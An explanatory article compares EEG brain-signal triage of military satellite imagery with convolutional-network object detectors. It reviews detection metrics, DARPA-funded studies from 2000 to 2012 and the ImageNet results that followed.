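# Deep learning image recognition versus brain-signal triage for military imagery

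## The two methods and how their detection rates are compared

EEG triage uses a viewer's brain activity to help search large aerial and satellite images. A person watches small pieces of the image flash past, usually five to ten a second, while electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). A computer ranks the pieces by the response that followed each one, and an analyst then inspects the top of the ranking. US defence programmes paid for much of the early work, from about 2000, when software recognised objects poorly. Neural networks now find vehicles, aircraft and buildings in overhead images without a human viewer, which raises the question of what EEG adds.

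Published detection rates for the two methods are easy to misread because EEG researchers score whole pictures, while computer-vision researchers mostly score boxes inside pictures. Researchers in both fields also use "human performance" to mean several different quantities.

### How EEG triage works

Image triage is a fast first sort that puts the images most likely to contain a target at the front of the pile. Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues (2010), in *In a Blink of an Eye and a Switch of a Transistor*, wrote the task as an optimisation problem. Take a pile of images D and a method T that reorders it. The best T is the one that maximises

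U(T(D)) − λC(T(D))

Here U grows as the interesting images move towards the front, C measures the resources used for sorting (mainly time), and λ sets how heavily C counts. T can be a program, a viewer with electrodes, or some mixture of the two. C matters for the comparison because EEG triage takes up a person's time on every image.

A program first cuts the large image into chips, small tiles that a viewer can take in at a glance. Manor, Mishali and Geva (2016), in *Multimodal Neural Network for Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Brain Computer Interface*, cut a satellite image of 100 square kilometres into 9,411 chips. Each chip covered 200 metres by 200 metres and overlapped its neighbours by half, so a building at the edge of one chip sat nearer the middle of the next. This probably helps, since Sajda and colleagues found that the brain signal weakens substantially as the target moves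 away from the centre of the chip.

The chips then appear one after another in the same place on a screen, a method psychologists call rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP). Sajda and colleagues showed each chip for 100 to 200 milliseconds, in blocks of about 100 chips with fewer than five targets per block. The routine has hardly changed since. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI*, showed ten images a second in sequences of 100, about 4% of them targets. Their 71 participants worked on three separate searches, and 20 of them looked for planes in satellite images. The search in *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI* (2025) comes closer to a military one because participants had to spot both civil and non-civil aircraft, which together appeared in 6% of the images.

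Targets have to be rare because the method relies on the P300, a positive brain response that begins about 300 milliseconds after a person notices a rare target. *Speed of Rapid Serial Visual Presentation of Pictures, Numbers and Words Affects* (Lees, McCullagh and colleagues, 2019) repeats earlier advice to keep targets below 10% of the images. But the viewer's attention drifts if there are too few targets, so Sajda and colleagues mixed in extra distractor chips to control the proportion of targets.

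Each of the 64 electrodes records about 100 samples during the second after a chip appears, so every chip yields some 6,400 numbers. The P300 is hard to find among them because, as Manor and colleagues note, noise and unrelated brain activity mask it in a single response. Averaging many responses reveals it clearly, but that would mean showing every chip many times, which defeats the purpose of a fast sort. The responses also overlap, because at ten chips a second, the one-second recording for each chip includes the arrival of the next nine.

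A program known as a decoder has to pull a score out of this. The one that Sajda and colleagues used works in two stages. It divides the second into ten windows of 100 milliseconds, and in each window k it takes a weighted sum of the voltages xᵢ at the electrodes:

yₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢxᵢ

The weights w are those that best separate the sums after targets from the sums after other images. The decoder then combines the ten windows with a second set of weights v, which gives the chip's score:

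y = Σₖ vₖyₖ

Because the decoder works in two stages, it sets only 64 weights at a time. A single-stage decoder would have to set 6,400 at once from perhaps 50 examples of targets. Many later decoders are neural networks, but they take the same kind of recording and return the same kind of score.

The weights come from a calibration session in which the viewer views blocks of chips with known targets. The system of Sajda and colleagues used 25 to 35 blocks, or roughly 3,000 chips. Li and colleagues report that decoders lose a good deal of accuracy when moved to a different search task without fresh calibration. Sajda and colleagues were therefore too optimistic in holding that the calibration images need not resemble those of the real search because the decoder detects the viewer's interest and has no information about the object itself.

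Finally, the computer sorts the chips by score and passes the list to an analyst. In Sajda and colleagues' system, the list opened in RemoteView, a program imagery analysts already used, and a toolbar let them jump from one high-scoring location to the next. They could still pan and zoom as usual. A high score only moves a location up the list, and a person looks again before anyone treats it as a find.

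### How an object detector works

An object detector is a model that locates and names objects in an image. It learns from pictures in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle or building and labelled it. Most detectors of the past decade contain a convolutional network, a neural network that learns small visual filters and applies them across the whole image. Filters in the early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and those in later layers respond to combinations of these features, such as the outline of a car roof. Training adjusts the filters until the model's boxes agree with the ones people drew.

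One example is YOLOv3, which appears repeatedly in work on vehicles. *An Optimized DNN Model for Real-Time Inferencing on an Embedded Device*, a paper about avoiding vehicle collisions, describes a version that its developers trained on a public collection of about 200,000 labelled images. The model divides a picture into a grid. Each cell is used to detect any object whose centre falls inside it, and the model outputs three candidate boxes per cell. Each box has a centre point, width, height and confidence score. The model repeats this at three scales to detect both large and small objects.

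Most of the candidate boxes contain no vehicle, so the user sets a confidence threshold, say 0.3, and the program discards every box that scores below it. A lower threshold keeps more of the real vehicles, but also more shadows and rooftops. EEG triage involves the same choice, since somebody has to decide how far down the ranking the analyst should read.

A deep learning detector needs examples of the target in advance. The P300, as Manor and colleagues point out, occurs when a viewer sees any rare thing they are looking for, so the viewer can search from a spoken description. However, EEG triage needs a viewer wearing electrodes throughout the search.

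### Measures for whole images

A method's *hit rate* is the share of target chips that it flags. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-target chips that it flags. Neither rate means much without the other, since a method that flags every chip has a hit rate of 100%.

Two further measures fold the pair into one number. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the hit rate and the share of non-targets that the method correctly leaves alone:

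balanced accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

Guessing gives 50%. The other measure, *AUC*, needs no threshold. It is the chance that the method scores a random target chip above a random non-target chip, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUC suits triage because triage produces a ranking, but a high AUC can make a method look better than it is. With an AUC of 0.9, an average of 10% of the non-target chips rank above a target, which is 990 empty chips in a pile with 9,900 non-targets.

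Plain accuracy, the share of all chips that a method classifies correctly, is a poor measure when targets are rare. In Manor and colleagues' experiment, about 10% of the chips were targets, and they point out that calling every chip a non-target would score 90%. For the same reason, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2022) report hit rate, false-alarm rate, AUC and balanced accuracy instead of plain accuracy in *Dynamic probability integration for electroencephalography-based rapid serial visual presentation performance enhancement*, even though a quarter of their images were targets.

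Even these terms need checking in each paper, because their definitions vary. In one comparison, Sajda and colleagues use "hit rate" for the fraction of all targets that an analyst finds per minute. This measures speed, so it can't be compared directly with an ordinary hit rate.

### What the rates mean for an analyst

In this example, a method with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 8% screens 10,000 chips, 100 of which contain a target. These figures are realistic. The best network of Manor and colleagues, which used both the EEG and the image, averaged a 78% hit rate and an 8% false-alarm rate, and their 100 square kilometres of imagery came to nearly 10,000 chips.

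The method finds 80 of the targets and misses 20. It also flags 8% of the 9,900 empty chips, which is 792 false alarms. The analyst therefore reviews 872 chips instead of 10,000, and about 9% of those hold a target, up from 1% in the original set. The 20 missed targets are among the 9,128 chips that nobody plans to look at again.

Balanced accuracy here is 86%. Plain accuracy is just under 92%, lower than the 99% a program would get by flagging nothing and finding no targets.

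The hit and false-alarm rates don't account for how common targets are, which matters a great deal to the analyst. The examples below apply the same two rates to 10,000 chips with different numbers of targets.

| Targets in the pile | Targets found | False alarms | Chips to review | Share of reviewed chips with a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 799 | 807 | 1% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 792 | 872 | 9% |
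| 400 (4%) | 320 | 768 | 1,088 | 29% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 720 | 1,520 | 53% |
| 2,500 (25%) | 2,000 | 600 | 2,600 | 77% |

The 4% row matches the proportion of targets used by Li and colleagues, the 10% row matches that of Manor and colleagues, and the 25% row matches that of Cui and colleagues. A real search over open country might well belong in the top row, where the analyst would go through about a hundred chips for each target. Laboratory results make triage look easier than it would be in such a search, whether it is done by software or EEG.

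The count of 872 chips also excludes the first viewing, in which a person watches all 10,000 for EEG triage. At ten chips a second, that takes 17 minutes without rests. Li and colleagues allowed about five minutes for each block of 1,400 images in the plane search, with breaks of two or three minutes between blocks. At that pace, 10,000 chips take around 50 minutes. If the analyst then spends one second on each of the 872 chips, the review adds another 15 minutes. Searching all 10,000 by hand at the same speed would take 2 hours and 47 minutes. EEG triage would therefore save well over half the time, before counting calibration, but miss a fifth of the targets. A detector with the same two rates would require only the 15-minute review. EEG triage is therefore worth the viewer's time only if it finds targets that the detector misses or if nobody has a suitable detector.

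### Why box scores do not compare with EEG scores

Computer-vision researchers usually report *average precision*, which is based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. A box typically counts as right if it has the correct label and overlaps the human-drawn box enough, often by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, and average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall. Papers that cover several kinds of object average the scores for each kind and call the result mAP (mean average precision).

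An EEG decoder returns one score for a whole chip, with no box to show where the target was. A detector can be scored on its boxes or on whole chips, and it can do well on either measure while doing poorly on the other. If a chip contains ten trucks and the detector finds one, its recall on that chip is only 10%, but that is enough for triage because the analyst will open the chip and see the rest. If the detector places its box badly around a lone truck, the box counts as an error in average precision, even though the detector has correctly put the chip in the analyst's queue.

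Average precision also doesn't include a false-alarm rate. Calculating that rate requires a count of the places where the detector correctly found nothing, and an image has no natural number of empty boxes. Precision also changes with the share of targets in the set, as the last column of the table shows. A detector with a high average precision on images full of vehicles would have a lower one on desert images with few vehicles.

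Night-time vehicle detection shows why published scores are hard to compare. *ZZ-YOLOv11*, a 2025 paper on vehicle detection, cites a mAP of 91.5% for a night-time detector derived from YOLOv3. Cui and colleagues also ran YOLOv3 on night-time vehicles and report an AUC of 0.867. These scores can't be used to rank the two detectors, because the mAP measures performance on boxes drawn around vehicles, the AUC measures performance on whole images, and the test images were different.

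Researchers can settle which method detects more only by computing the same image-level measures for both on the same chips. To do this, they can reduce the detector's output to one number per chip, such as the confidence of its strongest box. Cui and colleagues made a similar comparison by converting both the detector's output and the EEG into a probability that the image contained a target.

### Three meanings of "human performance"

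When a paper compares a detector with a human, the human result may come from an analyst with unlimited time, a viewer pressing a button during the rapid presentation, or an EEG decoder working from the viewer's brain signals. A US Army Research Laboratory study, *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance* (Marathe, Ries and colleagues, 2015), includes all three. Volunteers viewed scenes of a simulated desert town, two a second. The target was a person carrying a weapon. In one condition the non-target scenes contained no people, and in another some of them contained a person without a weapon.

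Marathe and colleagues simulated a system that hands the decoder's least certain images to an analyst with unlimited time. They assumed, without testing this, that the analyst would label every image correctly. Under that assumption, handing over the least certain 20% of images cut the overall error by 36%. Perfect labelling is plausible for clean simulated scenes but would be optimistic for a camouflaged vehicle in a blurred satellite image, and each mistake by the analyst would reduce the calculated gain.

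Marathe and colleagues recorded actual button presses and credited a press to an image if it came between 200 and 1,000 milliseconds after the image appeared. The median response took 515 milliseconds when the armed people were the only people shown, and 603 when unarmed people appeared as well. Matching presses to images this way works at two images a second with many empty scenes between the images of people. At ten a second, the same window would span eight images, and nobody could tell which one the viewer meant. Sajda and colleagues give this as a main reason for using EEG. They add that a viewer who has to press a button may think too long about the image and become more selective than a first sort requires.

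Some experimenters avoid the timing problem by asking for one answer per burst of images. In HeadIT's *RSVP Study*, a public dataset from the University of California, San Diego, participants watched clips of a satellite image of London at 12 a second for 4.1 seconds, then pressed one of two buttons to indicate whether they had seen a small airplane. Their answers show whether people can spot the target at that speed, but not which of the 49 or so clips contained it, so they can't be used to rank the clips.

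EEG papers most often report the third quantity, the decoder's score, though the label may not make this clear. Cui and colleagues report a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 20% for "human vision". The nine viewers also pressed the space bar when they saw a vehicle, but these are the decoder's rates, based on the viewers' EEG.

A decoder can miss a target because the viewer missed it, or because the viewer saw it but the decoder failed to pick the brain response out of the noise. Cui and colleagues warn that lapses of attention leave little or no response to decode. Lees and colleagues describe the "attentional blink", in which people often fail to notice a second target that follows the first by a tenth to half a second. Showing images faster also makes decoding harder. With 15 participants, Lees and colleagues found a significantly lower AUC when images stayed up for 100 to 200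 milliseconds than for 300 to 400.

The study by Marathe and colleagues shows roughly how much the performance of viewers and a decoder can differ. When the decoder only had to separate armed people from empty scenes, its AUC was above 0.97. When unarmed people were added, it wrongly flagged about 39% of them. The viewers' error rate on targets also more than doubled, but their button presses still had a median d-prime of 3.49. (D-prime measures how well someone separates two kinds of image, regardless of how willing they are to press the button. A hit rate of 96% with a false-alarm rate of 4% would give a d-prime of about 3.49.) The comparison is rough, because the d-prime covers the whole condition and the 39% covers only the unarmed people. Still, it looks as though the viewers could mostly tell who was armed, and the decoder's score failed to capture much of what they knew. A detector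 that beats an EEG decoder on the same images may therefore still be worse than the viewer whose EEG was decoded.

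## Why brain signals looked better than software, 2000 to 2012

In the 2000s, the people who built EEG triage systems believed software could not do the first sort by itself. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, started its Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts programme in 2005. According to *Mind Meld for Sat Sort*, a news item about the programme, DARPA considered the human visual system "still the best target detection apparatus". Amy Kruse, the programme's manager, told a conference that an analyst's brain registers a find long before the analyst is aware of it, and can signal it three times faster than the analyst can respond.

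### What software could recognise

Some of the plainest statements of the case came from Honeywell, an engineering company that worked for the programme. In *Neurotechnology for Image Analysis*, Mathan, Ververs and colleagues granted that computer vision systems could already do a first sort, but said that they were often less accurate than people and that they "fail to generalize to the extent that human analysts do". In *Rapid image analysis using neural signals* (2008), Mathan, Erdogmus and colleagues wrote, "Computers typically cannot interpret imagery as effectively as humans can". Sajda and colleagues wrote in 2010 that half a century of computer vision had succeeded mostly on highly constrained problems, and that general-purpose vision was "many years, if not decades, away".

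Generalising here means recognising an object in conditions one hasn't seen before. Someone who knows what a helipad looks like on a hospital roof will also recognise one that is half in shadow or painted a different colour. Software of the period often failed at this because engineers had designed much of it by hand.

The detector that Sajda and colleagues built for aerial images, for example, had a dictionary of simple features, such as edges and the boundaries between textures, and a set of rules in formal logic for assembling them into objects. Under these rules, an airfield was a group of straight lines (the airstrips) with some buildings (the terminals), and a building was a group of lines. Any one line might be faint or belong to something else, so the program tracked how much evidence supported each conclusion. A separate classifier, trained on labelled patches of ground about 200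 metres across, used texture to tell forest from desert or dense housing, so that the system could skip places where the target was unlikely to be.

Rules like these work as long as the image looks as the engineer expected. Snow can hide the edge of a runway, a low sun adds long straight shadows, and a canal has the same parallel edges as an airstrip. An engineer can write another rule for each of these, but even good rules for airfields are little help in finding missile launchers. People cope with most such changes without noticing them. Sajda and colleagues point out that a person who sees a picture for 50 milliseconds may know that it contained a car, though perhaps not which model.

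So the premise was reasonable, and as late as 2012 *Characterization and Robust Classification of EEG Signal from Image RSVP Events* gave the low accuracy of computer recognition as a reason for using EEG. But the EEG papers mostly did not measure that accuracy. Mathan and colleagues, for instance, gave no detection rate for any program in their 2008 paper.

Some of the examples were also weaker evidence for brain signals than they seemed. *Brainwaves Boost Intelligence*, a magazine article by Seffers about the DARPA programme, used the difference between a peaceful public gathering and a chaotic protest to illustrate the weakness of software. People could certainly judge that difference better than the software of the time, but a P300 shows only that a viewer noticed something they were looking for, so it carries little of the judgement that gave people the advantage.

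### Tests against random order and button presses

Gerson, Parra and Sajda (2006) reported the best-known early result in *Cortically coupled computer vision for rapid image search*. They recorded brain signals from five people with 59 electrodes while showing them images in rapid succession, then sorted a sequence of 2,500 images by the decoder's score. On average, 92% of the target images ended up among the first 250. The images were forest scenes, some with a person in them, rather than military imagery, according to Healy and Smeaton's *Optimising the Number of Channels in EEG-Augmented Image Search*.

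The experiment compared the EEG sort with random order, which would put about 10% of the targets in the first 250 images. The EEG sort put roughly nine times as many there, a large effect that shows the decoder worked. But any reasonably good program for finding people would also have beaten random order, and the experiment cannot show by how much.

A related paper, *Single-trial analysis of EEG during rapid visual discrimination*, used a harder baseline, the viewer's own behavioural response, and found that sorting images by EEG improved the search. This supports using EEG rather than a button press when a person is already viewing the images, but it doesn't settle whether a person should be viewing them.

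In a study from the University of California, San Diego, seven people searched for airplanes in clips of London, completing both a training session and a later test session. Only about 1% of the clips held an airplane. The decoder's median AUC was 0.97 when it was trained and tested within one session, and 0.87 when it was tested on the later one. In bursts where the viewer had pressed "no" although an airplane was there, the median was still 0.83. The EEG therefore held information about the airplane that was missing from the viewer's answer. The amount varied a lot from person to person, and for one viewer the decoder did no better than guessing on those missed airplanes.

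The experimenters had pasted clear, complete airplanes onto the satellite image, which made the search easier than a real one. They did not run a detection program on the same clips because they believed reliable software did not yet exist for many targets. They also thought rapid presentation might be slower than a normal search by an expert with good zoom software, because the clips have to be small and overlapping and the viewer needs rests.

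### Tests against manual search

DARPA wanted to know whether EEG would make analysts faster, so its contractors compared it with the way analysts already worked. Mathan (2006) described Honeywell's initial pilot and presented brain responses as a promising way to screen large volumes of imagery. Over three 20-minute sessions, volunteers looked for boats and ships in satellite images. A decoder trained on the first session still had an AUC of at least 0.90 on the third, which mattered because analysts say they work for about an hour at a stretch.

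Mathan and colleagues then timed two groups searching a satellite image of a peninsula for five targets: three golf courses, an oil depot and an oil tanker. Seventeen Honeywell engineers and scientists searched manually with GlobalMapper, a commercial program for panning and zooming. Six graduate students viewed the same image as 783 chips. The manual searchers took 7.2 minutes on average to find four of the five targets, while the students took 1.33 minutes.

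The students' times included only the flashing of the chips and left out setting up the electrodes, training the decoder and checking the results. At the fastest speed, 75 milliseconds a chip, one pass lasts 58 seconds, and the students made one or two passes. Two of the six had still not found all five targets after the second pass, whereas every manual searcher eventually did. The students also pressed a key when they saw a target, and the final map showed only the places near a key press, so the result can't be credited to EEG alone. On the other hand, Mathan and colleagues note that the manual searchers' times were shorter because they knew how many targets there were and could stop as soon as they had found them.

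The 2008 study was much better designed. Mathan and colleagues recruited seven military image analysts, had each of them search both ways, and gave them a military target, surface-to-air missile sites. The images covered more than 200 square kilometres on average. In the triage condition, six analysts saw ten chips a second, and the seventh, who struggled at that speed, saw six to seven. The computer again combined EEG with key presses, giving the EEG twice the weight.

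| | Triage | Manual search in GlobalMapper |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched per second | 0.86 sq km | 0.15 sq km |
| Missile sites found | 96% | 87% |
| Average number of false positives | 3.9 | 0.8 |

Only the difference in speed was statistically significant, so the analysts seem to have lost no accuracy, which is impressive for people who had never used rapid presentation before. The experimenters set the speed of the triage condition themselves when they chose how fast to flash the chips. Each chip covered 0.09 square kilometres, so an analyst who saw ten chips a second covered 0.9 square kilometres a second, and the slower analyst covered 0.6. Six analysts at 0.9 and one at 0.6 average 0.86, which is the reported figure. The sixfold gain excludes the time spent resting between bursts, training the decoder, and zooming in to confirm each hotspot. Some gain would surely remain if these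 were included, but it would be less than sixfold.

In *Phase I Analysis Report for UCSD/SoCal NIA Team*, Makeig (2007) gave DARPA an unusually detailed account of a similar test. The San Diego team first tried several speeds on volunteers and got an AUC of 0.77 at 60 images a second, 0.76 at 20 and 0.93 at five, although it was adjusting the decoder as it went. The team settled on 12 a second and brought in three government analysts to look for helipads. The clips came in bursts of 49, and after each burst the analyst pressed a button to report whether it had contained a target. Consecutive clips showed nearby places, so that if the decoder picked the clip next to the right one, the location would be only slightly wrong.

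On average, each analyst got through 16,662 clips in 41 minutes. The system flagged 99 of 111 helipads, a hit rate of 89%. It also flagged 3,054 clips that had no helipad, a false-alarm rate of about 18%. An analyst checking every flagged clip would open more than 3,100, and about one in 32 would have a helipad.

Searching another image by hand, the same three analysts found an average of only 28 out of 113 helipads in 34 minutes. EEG triage had found more than three times as large a share of the targets in a little more time, but Makeig warned against taking the comparison at face value and called the speed results "likely unrepresentative". The team realised only just before the analysts arrived that it needed a manual condition, and the analysts hurried through it, perhaps because of the instructions. They reported only how many helipads they had seen, so nobody could count their false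 alarms. The team got the total of 113 from a systematic search afterwards, without rapid presentation, so people who took their time could evidently find many more than 28.

Makeig's figures also provide rare evidence of how much the EEG contributed. The average AUC was 0.88 over all the bursts, but only 0.67 within bursts that contained a helipad and that the analyst had answered correctly. If the EEG had accounted for most of this performance, it should have picked out the right clip within a burst nearly as well as across the whole set. Much of the 0.88 seems to have come from knowing which bursts held a target, which the analyst's button press could supply. Makeig attributed the weak result within bursts to helipads that were faint, cut off at the edge of a clip, or packed several to a burst.

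One part of the test did favour EEG over software. For two of the three analysts, the team trained the decoder on airplanes and then used it to find helipads. Within the target bursts, it scored 0.66 and 0.71 for these two, against 0.65 for the analyst whose decoder was trained on helipads. A hand-built airplane detector would have been useless for finding helipads. This flexibility was a large part of EEG's appeal, although three analysts are too few to show that decoders transfer reliably between targets, and Li and colleagues later found that they lose accuracy between tasks.

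### The 300% claim

By the end of the programme, estimates of the gain varied. In its second phase, 12 Defense Department analysts searched images of 225 to 300 square kilometres for missile sites and urban helipads. Seffers cites programme documents that give a minimum improvement of 600% over traditional search. Todd Hughes, who managed the programme by then, was more cautious. He told Seffers that it might at least double an analyst's speed, but that nobody would know the precise gain until the final tests were over. Those tests compared three prototypes at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. The contractors Honeywell and Teledyne each built one, with Teledyne adding eye tracking to the EEG, and Columbia University built the third with a small company called Neuromatters.

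The claim of a 300% gain came from Neuromatters, which was selling its own system. The Kurzweil Library's *From bench to bunker* (2012), which summarizes a *Chronicle of Higher Education* article, repeats the company's figure without a baseline. Sajda, who led the work at Columbia, gave MIT Technology Review the same number as a target, saying they were "aiming to speed up" visual search by that amount. A 300% increase means four times the original speed. Sajda and colleagues did measure a fourfold gain over manual search in their 2010 paper, so the company may have meant that result.

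The 600% and fourfold figures, whichever is right, both compare analysts using EEG with analysts working without it, as do the Honeywell and San Diego tests. Manual search was the sensible baseline for an agency that wanted to help its analysts, since that was how they worked. But these comparisons can't show that a viewer's brain outperformed software, because none of them tested detection software. A mediocre software detector that halved the search area would also have made analysts faster.

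### Software first, brain first, or both together

Sajda and colleagues did include software, because they wanted to combine it with EEG. They described three ways of doing so.

One approach is to run the software first. A detector scans the whole image and passes its best candidates to the viewer as chips, each centred on a suspected target. Engineers set the detector to flag even doubtful candidates so that it misses few targets, and the EEG stage then filters out the false alarms. Engineers must know what the target looks like before they can build the detector.

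Sajda and colleagues tested this arrangement on a grey-scale satellite image of 27,552 by 16,324 pixels containing surface-to-air missile sites. They took the detector's top 40 chips, mixed in 760 distractors, and showed all 800 to five people at a rate of five chips a second. They set the cut-off on the combined ranking just low enough to keep every missile site that was among the 40 chips. At that cut-off, the combined system had about half as many false positives as the software alone.

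This is the best evidence from the period that EEG could add something to a detector, but the test was small. The cut-off depended on knowing the right answers, and the team used its own software. The viewers could not recover a missile site that the detector had left out of its top 40. The EEG stage also may not have saved any time. Flashing 800 chips at five a second takes 160 seconds, long enough for an analyst to open the 40 candidates directly and look at each for four seconds.

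The same doubt applies to the fourfold gain. Sajda and colleagues compared people who had both the detector's list of candidates and the EEG ranking with people who had neither. To measure the EEG's contribution, they needed a group that had the list but not the EEG ranking. The list alone reduced a huge image to 40 places, so it may well account for most of the gain.

The brain can also go first, which suits a user who cannot describe the target in advance, or a target for which nobody has built a detector. The viewer watches a sample of the images, and the decoder labels a few of them as interesting or not. Software then links similar-looking images in a network and spreads the labels to the rest of the collection, so that an unlabelled image takes on the label of its neighbours. Some of the EEG labels will be wrong, and the software reverses those that fit worst with the neighbouring images.

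In a test that used helipads as targets and showed ten chips a second, nine of the 20 chips that the EEG ranked highest were mistakes. Elsewhere in the paper, Sajda and colleagues put the error rate of EEG alone nearer 65%. After the software had spread and corrected the labels, three of the top 20 were mistakes. This slightly weakens the idea that recognising objects required a brain, since the viewer determined what to look for but the software removed most of the errors by measuring only visual similarity. However, the team had centred the chips on the helipads beforehand, which nobody could do in a real search, and the result depended on choosing the right number of EEG labels to feed in.

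In the last arrangement, the EEG decoder and the detector process the same images, and a program combines either the features they use or their final scores. Like the software-first system, it requires a target known in advance. Sajda and colleagues described this arrangement but did not test it, and the main results on fusion came later in the decade.

### Closing the loop

Pohlmeyer, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Closing the loop in cortically-coupled computer vision*, turned the brain-first arrangement into a cycle. The user picks a category of image and watches a rapid sequence drawn from a database. The decoder scores each image, and the software reorders the whole database by similarity to the highest-scoring ones. The system then uses these results to choose a new sample to show the user. It repeats the cycle until it has enough information, then gives a final ranking and a guess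 at the user's category.

The design's most obvious appeal was that it saved labour, because a person watched only samples and the software covered the rest. It also addressed what *An Iterative Framework for EEG-based Image Search* calls the "semantic gap", the difference between a computer's representation of an image and a person's description of it. Software could detect that two pictures had similar colours and textures, but could not recognise that both showed, say, a harbour. A few of the person's brain responses could guide the software towards images of harbours.

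Pohlmeyer and colleagues found that the cycle ranked images better than EEG scores alone, and better than a single pass through the EEG and the software. Both baselines were simpler versions of their own system, so the comparison shows that repeating the cycle helps but gives little evidence of how a detector trained on thousands of labelled harbours would have done. Brain signals supplied the labels in this system, and their value depended on labels being hard to get any other way.

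### The threat-warning system of 2012

DARPA also tried EEG on the ground, in its Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, begun in 2008 to help soldiers spot distant people and vehicles. DARPA (2012), in *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection*, put the miss rate of existing tools such as binoculars, cameras and portable radars at 47% or more. The new system used a 120-megapixel video camera on a tripod, with a 120-degree field of view. As in the software-first arrangement for satellite images, software picked out possible targets, here from live video, and an operator in an EEG cap then viewed them at about ten images a second.

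*HRL in Phase III Development of World's First "Cognitive-Neural" Binocular Threat-Warning System*, a statement from HRL Laboratories, which developed the system, reported that in earlier field tests the system outperformed expert users of binoculars in desert and tropical conditions. DARPA's 2012 figures are more useful here because they separate the software from the EEG. The camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. With the operator and the EEG cap, that fell to five an hour, out of 2,304 target events an hour, and the system recognised 91% of targets.

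Removing more than 99% of the false alarms is a far bigger effect than the halving that Sajda and colleagues saw with missile sites. But DARPA did not report what share of the targets the software found by itself, so readers can't tell how many real targets the EEG stage discarded along with the false alarms. DARPA also did not report a test in which the operator checked the same images by pressing a button. At 810 an hour, the false alarms came every four or five seconds, slow enough for a person to answer each by hand. The argument for the EEG cap was that it saved the operator's attention, since an hour's 2,304 events take less than four minutes to view at ten images a second.

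Detection rose from 91% to 100% when DARPA added a commercial radar to the kit, so 91% was not the most that machines could achieve.

DARPA did not say what set off the 810 false alarms, but it credited the software with catching slight events that can point to a threat, such as a passing bird or a swaying branch. Software that sensitive probably also raises many false alarms. DARPA measured the drop from 810 to five against the detection software of the time, so the size of the drop depended on how many false alarms that software raised. If it had raised 50 an hour, an operator could have removed at most 50 and would still have had to wear the same cap.

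## Convolutional networks reach overhead imagery, 2012 to 2018

In 2012, the year DARPA published its figures for the threat-warning system, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in naming the objects in photographs. Their network had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed visual features. Two years later, all the top entrants used convolutional networks.

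### How a convolutional network learns

To a program, an image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The first layer of a convolutional network consists of filters, which are small grids of weights, often three by three. The program lays each filter over every position in the image. At each position it multiplies the pixel values x by the weights w, adds up the results, and adds a constant b:

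y = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

Suppose a 3×3 filter has weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. The filter multiplies each pixel in a patch of the image by the matching weight and adds the results. Over a patch of even grey, the sum is zero. If the left column of the patch is dark (10) and the right column is bright (200), the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges, and it does so anywhere in the image because it uses the same nine weights at every position. A layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, and each produces its own map of responses. An EEG decoder takes the same kind of weighted sum over the signals from its electrodes.

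The network then replaces every negative response with zero. Without a step like this, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Pooling then shrinks the maps. A common version keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, halving the width and height. Small shifts in an object's position then matter less, and each filter in the next layer covers more of the original image, so later filters can respond to a corner, then a window, then most of a roof. The networks in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reduced a photograph 224 pixels wide to maps 14 cells wide.

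The last layers combine these maps into one score z for each category, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are guesses. For each labelled photograph, the training program calculates an error E = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct category. E is zero when p is 1, and it grows as p falls. The program then works backwards from the last layer to find how much E would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces E:

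w ← w − η ∂E/∂w

Here η sets the step size. This procedure is called gradient descent. He and colleagues ran it on batches of 128 photographs and went through their 1.2 million training photographs about 80 times, which took three to four weeks for the largest networks. They also randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the photographs so that the network could not rely on an object's exact position or tint.

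Most of the first-layer filters in these networks became edge and texture detectors without being programmed to. Sajda and colleagues had put much the same features into their aerial detector by hand, along with the rules for combining them, but these networks learn both through gradient descent. If a network mistakes canals for airstrips, an engineer can add labelled pictures of canals and train it again. The same program will learn to find missile launchers if someone supplies enough labelled pictures of them. The hard part was now collecting labels, which is easy enough for dogs and cars but much harder for launchers.

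### ImageNet and the human comparison

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) ran the contest and describe it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Each photograph had one correct label out of 1,000, and an entry could make five guesses per photograph. The error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

| Year | Entry | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Runner-up | 26.2% |
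| 2012 | Winner (Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Best network trained only on the contest's data | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Winner (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |
| 2014 | One trained person | 5.1% |
| 2015 | He and colleagues | 4.94% |

In 2012 the entries in second, third and fourth place finished within one percentage point of each other, while the winner led by nearly ten points, so its result was a break with earlier methods.

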